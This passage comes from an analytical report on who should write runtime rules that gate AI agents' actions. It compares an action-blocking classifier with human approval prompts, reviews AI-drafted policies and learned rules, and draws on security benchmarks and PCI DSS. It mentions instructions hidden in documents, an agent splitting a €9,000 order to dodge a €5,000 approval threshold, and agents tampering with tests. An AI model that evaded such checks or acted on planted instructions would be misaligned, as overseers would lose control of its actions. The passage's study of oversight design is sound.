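Joshi and colleagues propose a way to make some general rules enforceable. Their prototype uses a formal hierarchy of categories, in which a child's cancer record is a type of health record and a health record is a type of protected health information. A ban on reading protected health information then covers the cancer record without naming it. An industry body could write such a ban once for all hospitals, and each hospital would only have to classify its own records. The prototype can also attach a duty to a permission, such as telling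 the head of security after an agent installs software. Many requirements in standards are duties of this kind, and the policy languages Rego and Cedar cannot express them directly. In preliminary tests, the system returned verdicts in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulated the checks on agents' credentials. The ban would also not cover a record that a hospital had put in the wrong category.

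Another approach is to standardise the mechanism separately from the rules. The Agent Control Standard became public on 27 May, according to Fogel's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (2026), and OWASP's agent project had taken it over by September. It defines the points at which an agent platform must let outside software step in, including the start of a session, tool calls, reading and writing memory, and the creation of another agent (NHIMG, *Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 Exposes the Runtime Governance Gap*). The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* promises controls that companies can move from one agent framework to another. A shop that changed vendors could then keep its refund rule without rewriting it.

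That would be an advantage over rules tied to one product, but only if vendors adopt the same standard. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has a similar purpose, and so does a third specification, AARM, which has six core requirements. Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing* supports AARM. The industry doesn't yet have a single shared standard for the runtime mechanism, though providing one is supposed to be among its main strengths.

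## Who knows enough to write a rule that works

Even if every agent platform adopted the same checkpoints, somebody would still have to know which actions to stop there. To write a rule that blocks the email with the customer list but little else, an author has to understand four things. The first is how agents are attacked, for example through instructions hidden in a document. The second is how the model behaves, since it may take a vague request as permission even when nobody is attacking it. The third is the business, including which outside addresses belong to the company's accountant. The fourth is what the public will accept. Customers might object to a marketing firm getting their relatives' addresses even if the contract allows it.

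None of the four possible authors knows everything needed to write a rule that works. Vendors know about attacks and their own models but not the customer's business. Operators know that business but lack the vendors' knowledge of attacks and models. Regulators can learn from public comments what people will tolerate, and industry bodies can pool reports of attacks, but neither knows any individual business well.

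### Auto mode against human approval

The largest experiment on these questions comes from a vendor, Anthropic. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's classifier would replace permission prompts by default for new sessions on several plans, and reported a controlled comparison of the two.

A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

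The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 got past both. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

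Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts turned off. Nearly half of command-line users have written a standing permission for shell commands, often broad enough to let almost anything run. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The same users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some of what it shows them.

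The experiment has weaknesses. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live database might read more carefully. The study also counted only missed dangers, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and these were clear cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. It found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had first reported, partly because the classifier never saw some file edits.

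Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The experiment compares a vendor's classifier with a person approving one action at a time, not with an operator's written policy. A fixed rule against deleting shared branches would work as well after 50 prompts as after one. The result is a warning to everyone who writes rules, because it is tempting to escalate to a person when unsure where to draw a line. If a rule escalates dozens of times a day, the person will probably approve nearly everything.

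A smaller test in the same article gives better evidence of how much local knowledge matters. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The vendor's rules improved because they took in local facts, but software could look up these facts without asking the operator, which removes part of the operator's advantage. The operator still has an advantage on matters such as how generous a shop wants to be with refunds, which software can't look up unless somebody has written it down.

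### Which requirements can become runtime rules

What the public will accept usually reaches engineers in words such as "fair" and "proportionate". Koch offers a method for deciding which of these requirements a policy engine can enforce. It starts by taking a goal from a standard or a company policy and rewriting it as a list of seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Suppose a purchasing agent may send orders only to approved suppliers. The actor a is the agent, the action type x is creating an order, and the affected object r is the supplier's record. The condition φ is that the supplier is on the approved list. The decision δ is to allow or deny the order, the evidence ε is a record of what happened, such as a signed log entry, and the accountable owner o is the purchasing department.

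The next step is to score the requirement on six points. It suits a runtime rule if the harm has to be prevented, software can see the relevant facts in time, and the rule is precise. It should also need little social or ethical judgement, guard against mistakes that are hard to undo, and leave clear evidence. A requirement that scores badly belongs elsewhere, perhaps in system design, human review or a later audit.

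The approved-supplier list scores high because the software can look up the supplier before the order goes out. The rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 also scores high because the order includes the amount. Two other requirements fall partly outside the runtime check. The company limits the agent to purchasing systems mostly by giving it narrow credentials, and it can log every action as it happens but has to replay the log afterwards.

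The fifth requirement, that the ranking of suppliers be fair, explainable and contestable, scores low. If the agent puts a small new supplier last, the ranking doesn't show whether the reason was a high price or a bias towards well-known firms. An auditor might see a pattern over hundreds of rankings, and a buyer can correct a single ranking before placing an order. Koch therefore assigns this requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

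A company could substitute a precise rule for fairness, such as including at least one small firm on every shortlist. A policy engine could enforce that rule, but the agent might still treat the small firm unfairly. Koch warns against reducing a broad goal to a misleading shortcut. The engineer who chooses the shortcut is also deciding what fairness means, and may know very little about what suppliers or the public would accept.

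A high score doesn't make a rule effective either. An agent could avoid the €5,000 threshold by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500, unless the rule also counts earlier orders. Koch's method is a proposal that the paper doesn't test with an experiment, and the scores are one person's judgement. It still helps show why regulators find it hard to put what they know into runtime rules, since much of that knowledge concerns patterns and reasons that a check on a single action can't detect.

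### Rules drafted by AI

An operator who knows the business but can't write code could have a language model draft the rules, as Amazon's service already allows. Researchers usually grade such rules on precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, so low precision means many false blocks. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules blocked.

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs. For household robots in a simulator, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, although elsewhere it describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be recall. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented it in all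 eight.

Some of the model's rules were too permissive and others were too strict. When its examples named certain sensitive files, it protected those files and ignored similar ones. It missed that a kettle full of wine shouldn't go on a stove. Asked to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its driving rule stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, while the handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Wang and colleagues blame some of the false blocks on vague instructions and recommend more precise ones.

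The o1 model is now old, but newer work still limits what a model may write. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) has a language model break regulations into single requirements. Each must fit one of two logical forms, because free translation invites ambiguity and invention:

¬((¬P₁) U P₂)

□(P₁ → ◇P₂)

In the first formula, U means "until", so P₂ may not happen until P₁ has. The EU's rule on biometric matches fits this form, with P₁ as confirmation by two people and P₂ as acting on the match. The second formula requires P₂ to follow at some point whenever P₁ happens. For example, an agent that installs software must then tell the head of security. A requirement for "effective oversight" fits neither form. A policy engine can block a breach of the first form but not of the second, because without a deadline the notice could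 always come later.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often drafted rules fail to work at all. They gave a small open model the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated online shop, both from a standard test of customer-service agents. Of the 79 rules it drafted for the airline, 29 had structural faults, as did 7 of the 53 for the shop. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have begun. Another would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight.

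Simple software can catch these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the information each tool accepts. In a separate run without such checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't work. A much stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistake. With the checks, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent made a third as many changes but completed more of its tasks.

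Some errors pass every structural check. A telephone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time a request makes sense. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule on old conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

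A correctly translated rule can also be a poor fit for the business. In a simulated bank, a rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attackers, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Whether the added safety justifies blocking such payments depends on how the bank's customers pay their bills.

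### Expert-written and learned rules

Rules can also come from experience. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with expert-written rules and revise them using records of agent runs that people have marked safe or unsafe. They revise the rules because, they argue, expert rules go out of date as companies change models, tools and prompts.

In the worked example, the first rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that fetch software packages, so the system adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that reaches the network by another route, so the system adds a second rule for any run that reads login details and contacts an outside host. At each step, the system looks for the few conditions that set the rule's mistakes apart, tries several edits and keeps the best one.

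Ma and colleagues compared the expert rules, the revised rules and a language model that judged each run after seeing ten marked examples:

| Author of the decision | Code: dangerous runs missed | Code: false blocks | Household robots: dangerous runs missed | Household robots: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 31 | 35 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 12 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Expert rules, revised from records | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

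The experts' rules were too strict with code and too lenient with robots. The researchers had designed the safe code runs to resemble dangerous ones, so the 31 false blocks probably overstate how often the experts' rules would block safe runs in ordinary work. The robot figures seem to include runs that the system had learned from, because they cover all 52 dangerous runs in the collection. On robot tasks that the system hadn't seen, the revised rules had 80% precision and 88.9% recall, still far above the experts' 32.7% recall.

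*AgentGuard* (2026) also learns rules from runs that went wrong, in this case by coding agents. Each rule can include an "unless" clause, so a ban on tampering with software tests still lets an agent change a test when the task calls for it.

Learning rules from records favours whoever holds the records and can label them. Operators have the records of their own agents, and a vendor may have far more, depending on what its customers agree to share. A regulator usually has no such records. The learned rules also won't reflect what people would accept unless the labeller knows what that is. An employee might mark a run as safe because the shop lost nothing, even though a customer would have objected.

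None of these experiments includes rules drawn from a general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, so it is unknown how well such rules work compared with expert or learned rules. Koch's scoring gives some reason to think they would do well on approvals and access limits but badly on fairness.

### From writing to approving

If AI can draft a working rule in minutes, who writes it matters less than who decides whether it is right. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around that decision. The system splits a document into small statements, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each one. The software combines the approved statements into a plan of what the final policy must allow and deny. A model then writes the policy in Cedar, and a checker compares it with the plan.

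On 200 test cases, the resulting policy allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy in 89% of cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three of the failures were runs that didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy matched its plan, but the plan was wrong and had still passed review. In 17 of those, the plan required the policy to allow something that the reference denied.

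In the paper's example, a musician shares an album and writes that the producer may download any track. The approved condition allows any user marked as a producer to do so, not only the one who worked on the album. The checker can't detect the error because the policy matches what the reviewer approved, so only someone who knows what the musician meant would notice it.

Better drafting moves much of the dispute from writing rules to approving them, and it makes knowledge of the business more valuable. It also gives people another chance to approve something without reading it. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated their system with human reviewers. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is mildly encouraging, since approving a policy is more like approving a plan than like approving one command after another. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not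 because they have found a danger.

Readable rules should help. Ten practitioners who compared the revised rules of Ma and colleagues with a language model's explanations rated the rules easier to modify, at 4.83 out of 5 against 2.73. But someone who can easily edit a rule may still miss that it is wrong. In the airline test by Yu and colleagues, the policy forbade changes to basic economy flights but let passengers upgrade their cabin. The AI-drafted rule blocked the upgrades too, and so did the handwritten rule that the researchers used as their reference, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

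Approval also leaves someone else to choose the conditions that these systems build rules from, such as "the cabin is basic economy". People prepare these conditions in advance, and Yu and colleagues used 34 of them across three businesses. An approver can't add a rule about customers' relatives if the system can't tell a relative's address from a customer's. If the vendor prepares the conditions, it still decides much of what the operator can ask for.

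### A fair comparison of authors

An experiment that gave the same agent the same tasks under rules by different writers would settle who knows enough to write them. The airline test comes closest. It ran one agent on 50 tasks, five times each, and changed only the source of the rules. The agent completed 39.2% of its attempts with no rules, 42.8% with the handwritten set, 47.6% with rules drafted by the small model and 46.4% with rules drafted by the stronger one. Only the gap between the small model's rules and the handwritten ones was clearly larger than chance, and Yu and colleagues don't rely on it much.

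In that comparison, the researchers counted completed tasks, not harms or false blocks under each author's rules. They measured violations against the handwritten rules, so they couldn't fairly use violations to grade those rules. All the rules also came from the airline's policy, so the experiment compared ways of drafting rules, not what vendors, operators and regulators know.

A better test might run a shop's refund agent under four sets of rules: a vendor's default pack, the same pack with a page of local facts added, the shop's own policy, and rules drawn from a published standard. The tasks would mix ordinary refunds with attacks that none of the rule writers had seen. People who had written none of the rules would count the legitimate actions that each set blocked and the harmful ones it allowed, including those that harmed people outside the shop. The researchers would repeat the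 test at other businesses and after a change of model. If the vendor's pack with the page of local facts did as well as the shop's own policy, most of the operator's advantage in knowledge would consist of facts it could supply on that page.

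## What security benchmarks and compliance frameworks have achieved

Companies already combine shared rules with local facts to protect servers and websites. These rule sets are the main precedent for letting someone other than the operator write rules for agents, and some are more than twenty years old. Four of the best known divide the work differently:

| Framework | Who drafts it | Who approves changes | Who checks users |
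|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Benchmarks | Volunteer experts | The volunteers, by consensus | Users themselves, or auditors applying another standard |
| STIGs | Usually the product's vendor | The US Defense Department | Defence officials who assess each system |
| OWASP Core Rule Set | Volunteer developers | The project's developers | Users themselves |
| PCI DSS | A council founded by the card brands | The council | Merchants themselves, scanning firms and auditors |

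### CIS Benchmarks

A security benchmark is a published list of recommended secure settings for a product, such as an operating system or a network router. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) released its first one in 2000. CIS says it now has more than 100, covering over 25 vendors' product families, and that more than 12,000 security professionals help write them. For each setting, the benchmark gives the reason, the likely side effects and a way to check it.

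A few experts agree on a benchmark's scope, then write and test a draft. CIS invites anyone to review it, including the company that makes the product. A CIS employee and the experts work through the comments, allow about two weeks for final objections, and publish the benchmark once the group agrees. A vendor can argue for the setting it prefers but has to persuade the others. CIS can't make anyone use the benchmark, although PCI DSS and some other standards cite CIS benchmarks as a way to comply.

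Most benchmarks offer two levels. According to Dark Reading's *Security Via Consensus*, Level 1 contains basic settings that shouldn't noticeably affect performance, and Level 2 adds stricter ones for systems where security matters most. A third profile matches the Defense Department's guides. The levels help an operator who knows how much disruption it can tolerate but has no view on several hundred individual settings.

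CIS can show that many people use its benchmarks, but good measurements of how many attacks the benchmarks prevent are hard to find. Software can count how many of the recommended settings a server has. A high count is useful to an auditor because it shows that somebody followed the list, but it is weak evidence that following the list made attacks harder.

### STIGs

The US Defense Department has its own configuration guides, called Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes them, but software vendors usually write them because they know their products best, according to *Security Technical Implementation Guides*, a training course from MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government. The vendor builds on existing requirements. MITRE describes three layers: general requirements for all networks, operating systems or applications;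 a version for one type of technology, such as container platforms; and the STIG for a single product.

DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025) sets out how a vendor gets a STIG approved. DISA first decides whether the department needs one. It then sends the vendor a template with every requirement the STIG must address. The vendor completes ten of them within two weeks as a trial, and submits fuller drafts in stages with deadlines of 30, 60 and 90 days. For each requirement, the vendor states whether an administrator can configure the product to comply, whether it always complies, whether it can't comply, or whether the requirement doesn't apply.

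Where the product is configurable, the vendor writes a check and a fix. In one of DISA's sample checks, an administrator runs a command that lists any Bluetooth components on a computer, and the computer fails if the command returns anything. The vendor also proposes a severity category. Exploiting a Category I weakness would directly and immediately cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. Exploiting a Category II weakness could cause such a loss, and a Category III weakness makes other protections less effective. DISA's experts verify the categories and try the checks and fixes on the product. They can send the draft back or reject it, and a senior official gives the final approval.

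This seems a good model for agent platforms because it uses the vendor's knowledge without giving the vendor the final decision. A public body could send Microsoft or AWS a requirement such as "the host must block the tool call if the policy engine crashes", ask the company to write the exact steps for its own product, and then crash the engine to check that the host blocks the call.

The process has weaknesses that an agent version could inherit. If a vendor says its product always meets a requirement but has no documents to prove it, DISA accepts a signed letter. DISA also publishes only the requirements that an administrator can configure. Defence officials can request the list of requirements that a product can't meet, but a private company using the public guide won't learn about those known gaps. A STIG also doesn't give anyone permission to buy or use the product, because other officials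 decide that.

The process can also be slow. If nobody is available to work on a guide, the vendor waits six months and asks again. Some vendors, including VMware, publish unofficial "readiness guides" in the meantime, according to STIG Viewer, and critics object that nobody independent has tested them. The process can go faster when both sides want it to. DVIDS's *DISA Team Develops New STIG Process* (2013) reported that the guide for Samsung's Knox, a secure version of Android, was ready before the product went on sale. Vendors can still apply using DISA's *Vendor STIG Intent Form* (2026). But as with the CIS Benchmarks, there is little public evidence about how many attacks STIGs prevent.

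### The OWASP Core Rule Set

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules, is closer to runtime rules for agents because web firewalls use it to make decisions about live traffic. These firewalls inspect each request to a website before the site acts on it. Volunteers maintain the CRS, and more than ten commercial products include it, according to *ModSec-Learn* (2024).

Each rule that matches a request adds points to the request's score instead of blocking it directly. A critical rule adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. After all the rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if its score has reached a threshold, normally 5. At that threshold, a request that matches only one warning or one notice gets through, but the firewall blocks a request that matches both because its score is 5.

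Kaptein and colleagues' formula for agents combines small suspicions in a similar way, which can lead to a false block. The Core Rule Set is less prone to this problem because one project assigns all the points, whereas an agent's rules may come from several authors.

OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains why a site owner with too many false blocks shouldn't raise the threshold to 10. More than 50 rules look for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. But a rarer attack may match only one rule and score 5, and a firewall with a threshold of 10 would never stop it. The project complains that some vendors, such as Cloudflare, set the default well above 5. Although operators can set the threshold themselves, choosing it well requires knowing how many rules cover each kind of attack, which the rule writers know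 and most operators don't.

The project gives operators a different control, the paranoia level, which determines how many rules run. Each level keeps the rules of the one below and adds more:

| Paranoia level | Suggested use | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any website | Very few |
| 2 | Sites with real user data, such as an online shop | Some |
| 3 | Online banking | Many |
| 4 | The most valuable systems | A large number |

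An operator may need many weeks to deal with the false blocks at level 4, according to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*. The firewall can run the level 2 rules while counting only level 1 towards a block. A shop can then see which customers the stricter rules would have stopped without those rules blocking anyone, much like the log-only mode in AWS's service for agents.

### Tuning out false blocks

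Suppose someone using the blogging software WordPress publishes a post with the HTML tag `<h1>` in its heading. Attackers also use HTML tags to plant malicious scripts, so a level 2 rule matches the tag and the firewall may block the post. WordPress already checks which tags a post contains, but the firewall has no information about that check.

The owner fixes this with an exclusion, which makes that one rule skip that one field. The rule still protects the rest of the site. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* strongly discourages owners from editing the rule itself, because the next update would overwrite the edit. The project also supplies ready-made exclusions for WordPress and other popular software, so thousands of blogs don't each have to solve the same problem.

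The most useful lesson here for agents is probably to keep local exceptions in a separate file, because an operator who edits a copy of a vendor's list misses later improvements to the original. Claude Code allows this kind of editing.

Exclusions still need upkeep. In its May guide to moving from version 3 to version 4, OWASP CRS (2026) suggests that some sites discard all their exclusions and start again, including sites where nobody remembers what the exclusions were for. The firewall should then run for at least two weeks without blocking anything, while the owner collects false alarms and writes new exclusions. Owners who had recorded the reason for each exclusion could keep the good ones.

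### Shared rules against vendors' rules

Tests of the Core Rule Set are easier to find than tests of the CIS Benchmarks, since researchers can attack a website repeatedly. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested the rules at paranoia level 1 by running an attack tool against a practice website. The rules caught 792 of 901 SQL injection attempts, or 87.9%. That is respectable for a free rule set at its most lenient level, but results from one tool and one website may not generalise.

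Vendors' managed rules are the main alternative to the Core Rule Set. Cloudflare says it updates its own rules rapidly when someone discovers a new software flaw, while the Core Rule Set often needs manual tuning and "remains relatively static". The comparison is with version 3.3, which version 4 has since replaced. Cloudflare does update faster, but in 2019 its rapid process deployed a faulty rule to all its customers at once.

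The largest comparison comes from Check Point, which sells a web firewall and tested it alongside several competing products in December 2025. The test used 1,040,242 legitimate requests from 692 real websites and 74,284 attacks, and open-appsec has published the data and method so that others can repeat it. Check Point's *WAF Security Test Results 2026* (2026) reports that Imperva's product caught 97% of the attacks and Cloudflare's caught 63.46%, both with almost no false blocks.

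Check Point's *WAF Comparison Project 2026* (2026) lists the Cloudflare entry as running Cloudflare's managed rules and the OWASP rules together. The test therefore can't separate the effects of the two rule sets, and Cloudflare's low score doesn't show that shared rules work better than a vendor's own. The score may depend as much on the settings as on who wrote the rules.

Check Point also tried hiding attacks inside very large requests. Several products, including Cloudflare's and F5's, let these through without inspecting them fully. AWS and Microsoft's Azure were stricter, which could cause problems for websites that legitimately send a lot of data. The designer of an agent's policy engine must also choose how strict to be when an agent proposes an action with more text attached than the engine can read.

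### PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to anyone who handles card data. Visa released the first version in December 2004. Two years later Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded a council to maintain it. The standard has 12 main requirements, from firewalls and encryption to staff policies. Version 4.0, published in 2022, is 360 pages long, up from 139, mostly because of added guidance.

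The PCI Security Standards Council writes the payment card standard, PCI DSS, and approves the firms that check compliance, but it has no legal authority over merchants. Each merchant has a contract with a bank that processes its card payments, and the bank demands proof of compliance. The council publishes no list of penalties. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry reports of penalties from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, and point out that a bank may hesitate to punish its own customer. A few US states have also put parts of the standard into law. Nevada's statute requires businesses that accept cards to follow the current version, so the council can change a legal duty there by publishing a new one.

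Larger merchants face closer checks. Every merchant fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and has a scanning firm probe its website from outside each quarter. In general, only merchants with more than six million card transactions a year always need a visit from an auditor. The scan can't detect whether a merchant stores unencrypted card numbers in its database, so for most small merchants the only evidence on this point is their own answer to the questionnaire.

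In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the scanning firms by building a fake online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the council's rules required the shop to fix 26 of those before passing. The researchers paid for scans or used free trials, fixed only what each firm insisted on, and asked for another scan.

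All six firms certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest left 7 of the 29 flaws unfixed, and the most lenient, which wasn't on the council's approved list, left 25. None of the six noticed that the shop's login page was open to SQL injection. The researchers then ran a lighter set of tests on 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification.

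PCI DSS has had quarterly outside tests for years, and they missed a great deal. AIUC-1 also relies on regular testing by outsiders, so it could have the same problem. Someone needs to check how well the testers find faults, preferably by giving them an agent whose faults are already known.

### Compliance over time

Verizon audits companies against PCI DSS and has tracked the share that meet every requirement at an interim check, some months before the annual assessment. Nearly all had passed an earlier assessment. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) put the share at 7.5% in 2012 and 11.1% in 2013. It reached 20% in 2014, judging by the failure rate in Digital Transactions, and peaked at 55.4% in 2016. By 2019 it had fallen to 27.9%. It rose to 43.4% in 2020 and then fell every year, to 14.3% in 2023, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

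The numbers probably make the companies' security look worse than it was. A company that misses one control out of hundreds counts as a failure, and in 2023 the companies lacked only 4.5% of the required controls on average. Many were also busy preparing for version 4.0. The samples also seem to have been small. Verizon's percentages for the main requirements fit about 34 companies in 2022 and 63 in 2023, so the last fall would have been from 11 companies out of 34 to 9 out of 63.

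The requirements that companies fail have changed less from year to year than the overall totals. From 2014 to 2023, companies most often failed the requirement to test their security regularly. Only 47.6% fully met it in 2023, while 90.5% met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit. Encryption tends to keep working once set up, whereas someone has to repeat the tests every few months. Runtime rules for agents also need repeated attention.

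### Whether compliance prevents breaches

Supporters of PCI DSS cite the findings of breach investigations. Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* stated that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant at the time. According to eWeek, a later report found that only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed breach of card data met the requirement to track and monitor access.

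The council has gone further and argued that attackers can't breach a company that fully complies, so any breached company must have fallen short. Vijayan (2015) noted that this sounds circular. If the council is allowed this defence, no breach can count as evidence against its standard. Target, the US retailer, was certified as compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013, and the council's argument doesn't help its customers, who needed a certificate they could rely on before the breach.

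Verizon's finding is also weaker than it sounds. If only one company in ten is fully compliant at any given moment, a random sample of ten has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no compliant companies, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Besides, investigators know how the attacker got in, so they may find gaps that an ordinary auditor would miss.

Comparing breached companies with others is more informative. Verizon found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than its usual PCI clients (Prince, 2010). A survey for Imperva, which sells security products, found that 63% of compliant organisations had at most one breach, compared with 22% of non-compliant ones, according to Dark Reading. However, 88% of respondents did not agree that compliance reduces the number of breaches.

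Even if companies that comply with a standard reported far fewer breaches than those that don't, that wouldn't prove the standard was the cause. Compliant companies probably have bigger security budgets and more careful managers, and might have had fewer breaches anyway. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because a company with good monitoring notices breaches that a careless one never discovers.

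*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), a study of a different security method, acknowledges both difficulties. Some of the organisations studied went from logging under 20% of their systems to over 93% during the study, so they were counting incidents differently by the end. The study also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the method worked better than any other organised effort would have.

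Park and Hastings compared PCI DSS with laws. They give it a success rate of 32%, against 92% for HIPAA and 87% for GDPR, and conclude that stronger enforcement goes with better compliance. Their numbers can't support this conclusion, though it may be true. The 32% comes from Verizon's interim checks, while the HIPAA figure is one minus 10,000 times the share of organisations that received a penalty. With 22 penalties among two and a half to three million organisations, that gives about 92%, and it would give 100% if the regulator had never penalised anyone.

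Another approach is to examine real attacks and ask which controls would have stopped them. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) did this for a British certification scheme that covers a few basic protections. Prompt software updates would have helped in 19 of 45 incidents, or about 42%, compared with 87.5% in an earlier study. This method avoids comparing careful companies with careless ones, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the results depend heavily on which incidents the researchers choose. It also leaves out attacks that updates had already prevented.

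A better test might compare merchants just above and just below PCI DSS's threshold of six million transactions a year. Merchants above it must have an auditor, while those below may not need one, and the two groups are probably otherwise alike. If the audited merchants had fewer breaches, the audits would be the likely reason. Researchers would need breach records from the banks or card brands. Until somebody tries this, the best guess is that PCI DSS helps somewhat, because it requires sensible measures such as encryption and updates, but nobody knows how much.

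### How far the comparison with agents holds

Much of the experience with security benchmarks and compliance frameworks carries over to agents, including the use of shared defaults, local exceptions kept alongside the shared rules, and version numbers to identify the edition in use. These practices were hard to develop, and anyone writing rules for agents should take them into account.

Some agent controls are also simple enough to check with a benchmark. A STIG-style guide for a policy engine could have an administrator confirm that the engine denies by default and fails closed, and that its connection to the gateway isn't in log-only mode.

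The comparison does not hold for an agent's behaviour. DISA tells vendors that a fix must leave a system in the same state however many times an administrator applies it. An agent that gets the same request twice may read different files and use different tools. *sec-certs* (2023) points out that even for ordinary products, a certificate covers only one fixed configuration, and that researchers have found critical flaws in products with high ratings. An agent's configuration includes a model that its vendor may replace, and its behaviour also depends on the documents it reads.

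An administrator can check for Bluetooth components with one command, but a tester has to run an agent many times and may still learn little. Suppose an agent mishandles 1% of its tasks. Someone who tried it 100 times would have about a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the agent handled 10,000 tasks a day, it would make about 100 mistakes daily.

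Fixed rules avoid part of this problem. A tester can check a $500 refund limit without predicting why an agent might try to refund $600. The tester only needs to confirm that the gateway refuses the request and that the agent has no other route to the payment system. Both are settings, which people who write benchmarks have long experience with.

Even the Core Rule Set is a poor guide to the harder case of the email with the customer list. People outside a company can write a rule that recognises SQL injection because ordinary customers seldom type database commands into a form. But an email that leaks the list may look just like the one the company sends its accountant every month, so a shared rule would work only if the company had labelled the database as sensitive and listed the accountant as an exception.

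## Whose interests the rules come to serve

Whoever decides which recipients count as exceptions can also favour some of them. A vendor's rule pack might let an agent save files freely to the vendor's own storage service but require a person's approval before it saves them to any competing service. Such a rule would steer customers away from the vendor's rivals, even if the vendor could truthfully say that it knows its own service best.

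In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule costs a million customers $2 each a year and earns one company $2 million. Hardly any customer will spend a day opposing it, but the company can pay someone to defend it full time.

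One of Stigler's examples was the limits US states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, supposedly to protect roads. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and Stigler found stricter limits in states where rail journeys were short, even after allowing for road quality. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the railways asked for the limits.

Carpenter and Moss (2013) set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. A critic has to explain what the public interest requires and show that the rule moved away from it, towards the industry's interest. The critic also needs evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it, so a rule that merely happens to suit an industry doesn't count as captured. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, and a partly captured rule may still be better than none. Some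 firms want rules that keep competitors out, while others press for weaker rules or enforcement.

### How it could happen to each author

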